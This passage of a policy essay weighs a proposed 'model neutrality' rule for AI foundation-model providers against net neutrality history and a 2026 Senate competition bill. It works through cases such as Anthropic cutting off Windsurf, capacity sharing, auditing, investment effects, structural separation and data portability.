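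Net neutrality rules barred internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or selling some of them priority. The FCC adopted its strongest rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 after a change of president and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that the FCC had no power to regulate broadband providers as common carriers. California's own net neutrality law survived a court challenge and still applies.

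This history supports Ramzanali and Rajan's preference for a law over an agency's rule, and suggests that states could act if Congress did not. But model neutrality would be harder to check than net neutrality was. Anyone can measure whether a film from one website arrives more slowly than a film from another, but a model's answers can differ in quality even when they arrive equally fast.

### Bills in Congress

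Neither Congress nor any state appears to have taken up the neutrality text. The closest federal bill is the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, which Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in June 2026. Earlier versions won committee votes in 2021 and 2022 but never became law, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

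| | Neutrality draft | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any company that offers a foundation model | Platforms whose owner averages at least $175 billion a year in revenue and which reach 34% of Americans over 12, or 34% of households as subscribers |
| Main prohibition | Unreasonable discrimination among similar customers | Favouring one's own products, or enforcing terms unequally, in a way that materially harms competition |
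| Security defence | An exception with unclear wording | The company must prove that the measure was necessary, consistent, narrow and not a pretext |
| Who can sue | Left open | The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general |
| Penalty | Left open | 1% to 10% of US revenue for the period of the violation |

The Senate bill's definition of a platform includes digital assistants, so it could protect a hotel or shop that customers reach through one. But the bill's revenue threshold, an average of $175 billion over two years, excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that earned $50 billion one year would have to earn $300 billion the next to reach that average. *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (Nicastro, 2026) lists the companies the bill would cover as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Google would have to treat outside services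 fairly in Gemini if Gemini reached the user threshold, perhaps by counting users of similar Google products. OpenAI could still favour its own services in ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT has more users than Gemini.

The bill is also a poor fit for the sale of models, because it was written for services that connect users with content, sellers or information. Replit, an independent coding app, has endorsed it anyway.

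The Senate bill has two features that would improve the neutrality draft. A company can use the security defence only if it recorded, at the time, its purpose and the risks it wanted to address. This would help separate real security concerns from later excuses. A court could also order a platform to restore access for up to 120 days while a case continues. Windsurf lost most of its direct supply for about six weeks, so an ordinary lawsuit would have come too late.

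More than 30 groups oppose the bill, partly because it would regulate companies without proof that they have market power. ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), whose signatories include the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, also predicts slower innovation. The market-power objection applies even more strongly to the neutrality draft, which would cover a provider with 1% of the market.

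A House bill from March 2026 would require companies to disclose how they build, train and deploy foundation models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026), but it would not require them to treat customers equally.

### Three hard cases

Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf when OpenAI was trying to buy it. They are probably right, because OpenAI had not completed the purchase and other coding apps kept their access. OpenAI's planned withdrawal from Cursor is a harder case, since SpaceX already owned Cursor and also develops models. The draft rule's exceptions do not mention competitors, which suggests that a rival's ownership alone would not justify refusing access. OpenAI would have had to argue that Cursor was different from other customers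 because SpaceX might copy OpenAI's models.

A neutrality rule could require a provider to offer safeguards, such as the limits on using OpenAI's output that SpaceX later accepted, before refusing service. It should also let a provider refuse a customer that rejects reasonable safeguards.

Security restrictions are easier to judge if they apply to a type of use. Anthropic could still have limited Claude Fable 5's help with building AI if it applied the limit equally, but the duty to publish its policies would have barred it from doing so secretly. The release of Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners is harder to judge, because a company left out might be just as trustworthy as one that Anthropic chose. Anthropic could publish its security requirements and admit every company that met them, or explain why it could safely supervise only a dozen.

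In the third case, a provider gives its own app a model it has not released to others. The draft bars providers from discriminating through "version availability". If that ban covers the provider's own apps, Anthropic could not offer a new model only in Claude Code for months. But a provider has good reason to try a new model on a small group of its own users first, because it can watch for failures and withdraw the model quickly.

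A fixed limit on how long a provider can keep a model exclusive to its own app would be simpler than arguing over what delay is reasonable. Suppose an exclusive model lets the provider's app win 7% of its competitors' customers each month. The app would win about 25% of them in four months, but only 7% if exclusive use were limited to one month. The provider could also comply by delaying the model's release in its own app, in which case nobody would get the model any sooner. Equal access would not guarantee equal results, since a provider can train the model to work especially well with its own app's tools.

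### Safety, capacity, quality and investment

Safety is a serious objection if a provider has to win a lawsuit before it can cut off a dangerous customer, but a much weaker one if the provider can act at once and justify itself afterwards with records made at the time. A bigger risk is that providers hesitate to refuse doubtful customers because each refusal could lead to a lawsuit. Letting only public authorities sue would reduce that risk, but small apps would then have to wait for an agency to take up their case.

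When capacity is short, a neutral provider could fill the same fraction of every app's demand. Suppose it can serve 100 units, and its own app requests 60 while outside apps request 90. Filling two-thirds of each would give its own app 40 units and the outside apps 60. If the provider served its own app first, the outside apps would get 40.

Price tiers could undo this protection. If the provider charges a high price for priority, its own app can pay it because the money stays within the company, but an outside app bears the full expense. A neutrality rule would therefore need to limit the price of priority, perhaps to what it costs to provide, and a regulator would have to calculate that cost. This is the kind of price-setting the Supreme Court wanted to avoid in *Trinko*.

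An auditor with access to the provider's records could detect small differences in quality that outsiders would struggle to notice. Suppose answers take ten seconds on average and typically vary by five seconds either way. The auditor could reliably detect an average gap of about 0.02 seconds by comparing a million similar requests from the provider's app with a million from outside apps. The auditor would find it harder to judge whether the answers are equally good, but could check that both sets of requests went to the same model with the same settings.

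A neutrality rule could either raise or lower investment in new models. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to build and would earn $900 million from API sales, plus $300 million from the head start it gives the provider's own app. If neutrality cut the value of that head start to $50 million, the model would earn only $950 million and the provider would not build it. But app makers might also build more if they no longer feared losing access. If that added $100 million to API sales, the provider would earn $1.05 billion and build the model. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

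The duty to publish all prices and discounts could also discourage price cuts, because in a market with three large sellers, each could see at once when another cut its price. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers actually charged, and prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Providers could instead report their discounts privately to the regulator.

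### Separation and portability

Structural separation would bar a company from both selling models and owning apps that compete with its customers. It would remove the provider's motive to favour its own app, so a regulator would not have to measure speed or quality. Congress used this approach in 1906, when it prohibited railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

Separation would be expensive for model providers. OpenAI would have to sell ChatGPT or stop selling its models to other companies, and users would lose the savings they get when a provider doesn't charge itself a markup. The line between model and app is also becoming harder to draw, because a model that can operate a computer by itself already does much of what an app does. Separation also wouldn't stop refusals unrelated to competing apps, such as one caused by a feud between two executives.

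A milder version would let a provider keep its apps in a separate subsidiary that buys the model on the same published terms as everyone else. The FCC required something similar in 1971, when it let telephone companies offer data processing only through separate companies. The subsidiary would clearly be a customer under the neutrality draft, which would close the gap over Claude Code. But it would still have little reason to care what it paid for the model, because the money would go to its parent company.

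Data-portability duties would make it easier for customers to leave, whatever the provider's motives. An app developer could use the examples, test results and settings built up with one model to adapt another. The Senate bill would give businesses a right to move the data they generate on the largest platforms. App developers might benefit more from a right to train a small replacement model on answers they have already paid for, since providers' terms now restrict such training.

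Data portability would have done little for Windsurf, because many of its customers wanted Claude itself, and exported data can't replace a model that only one company sells.
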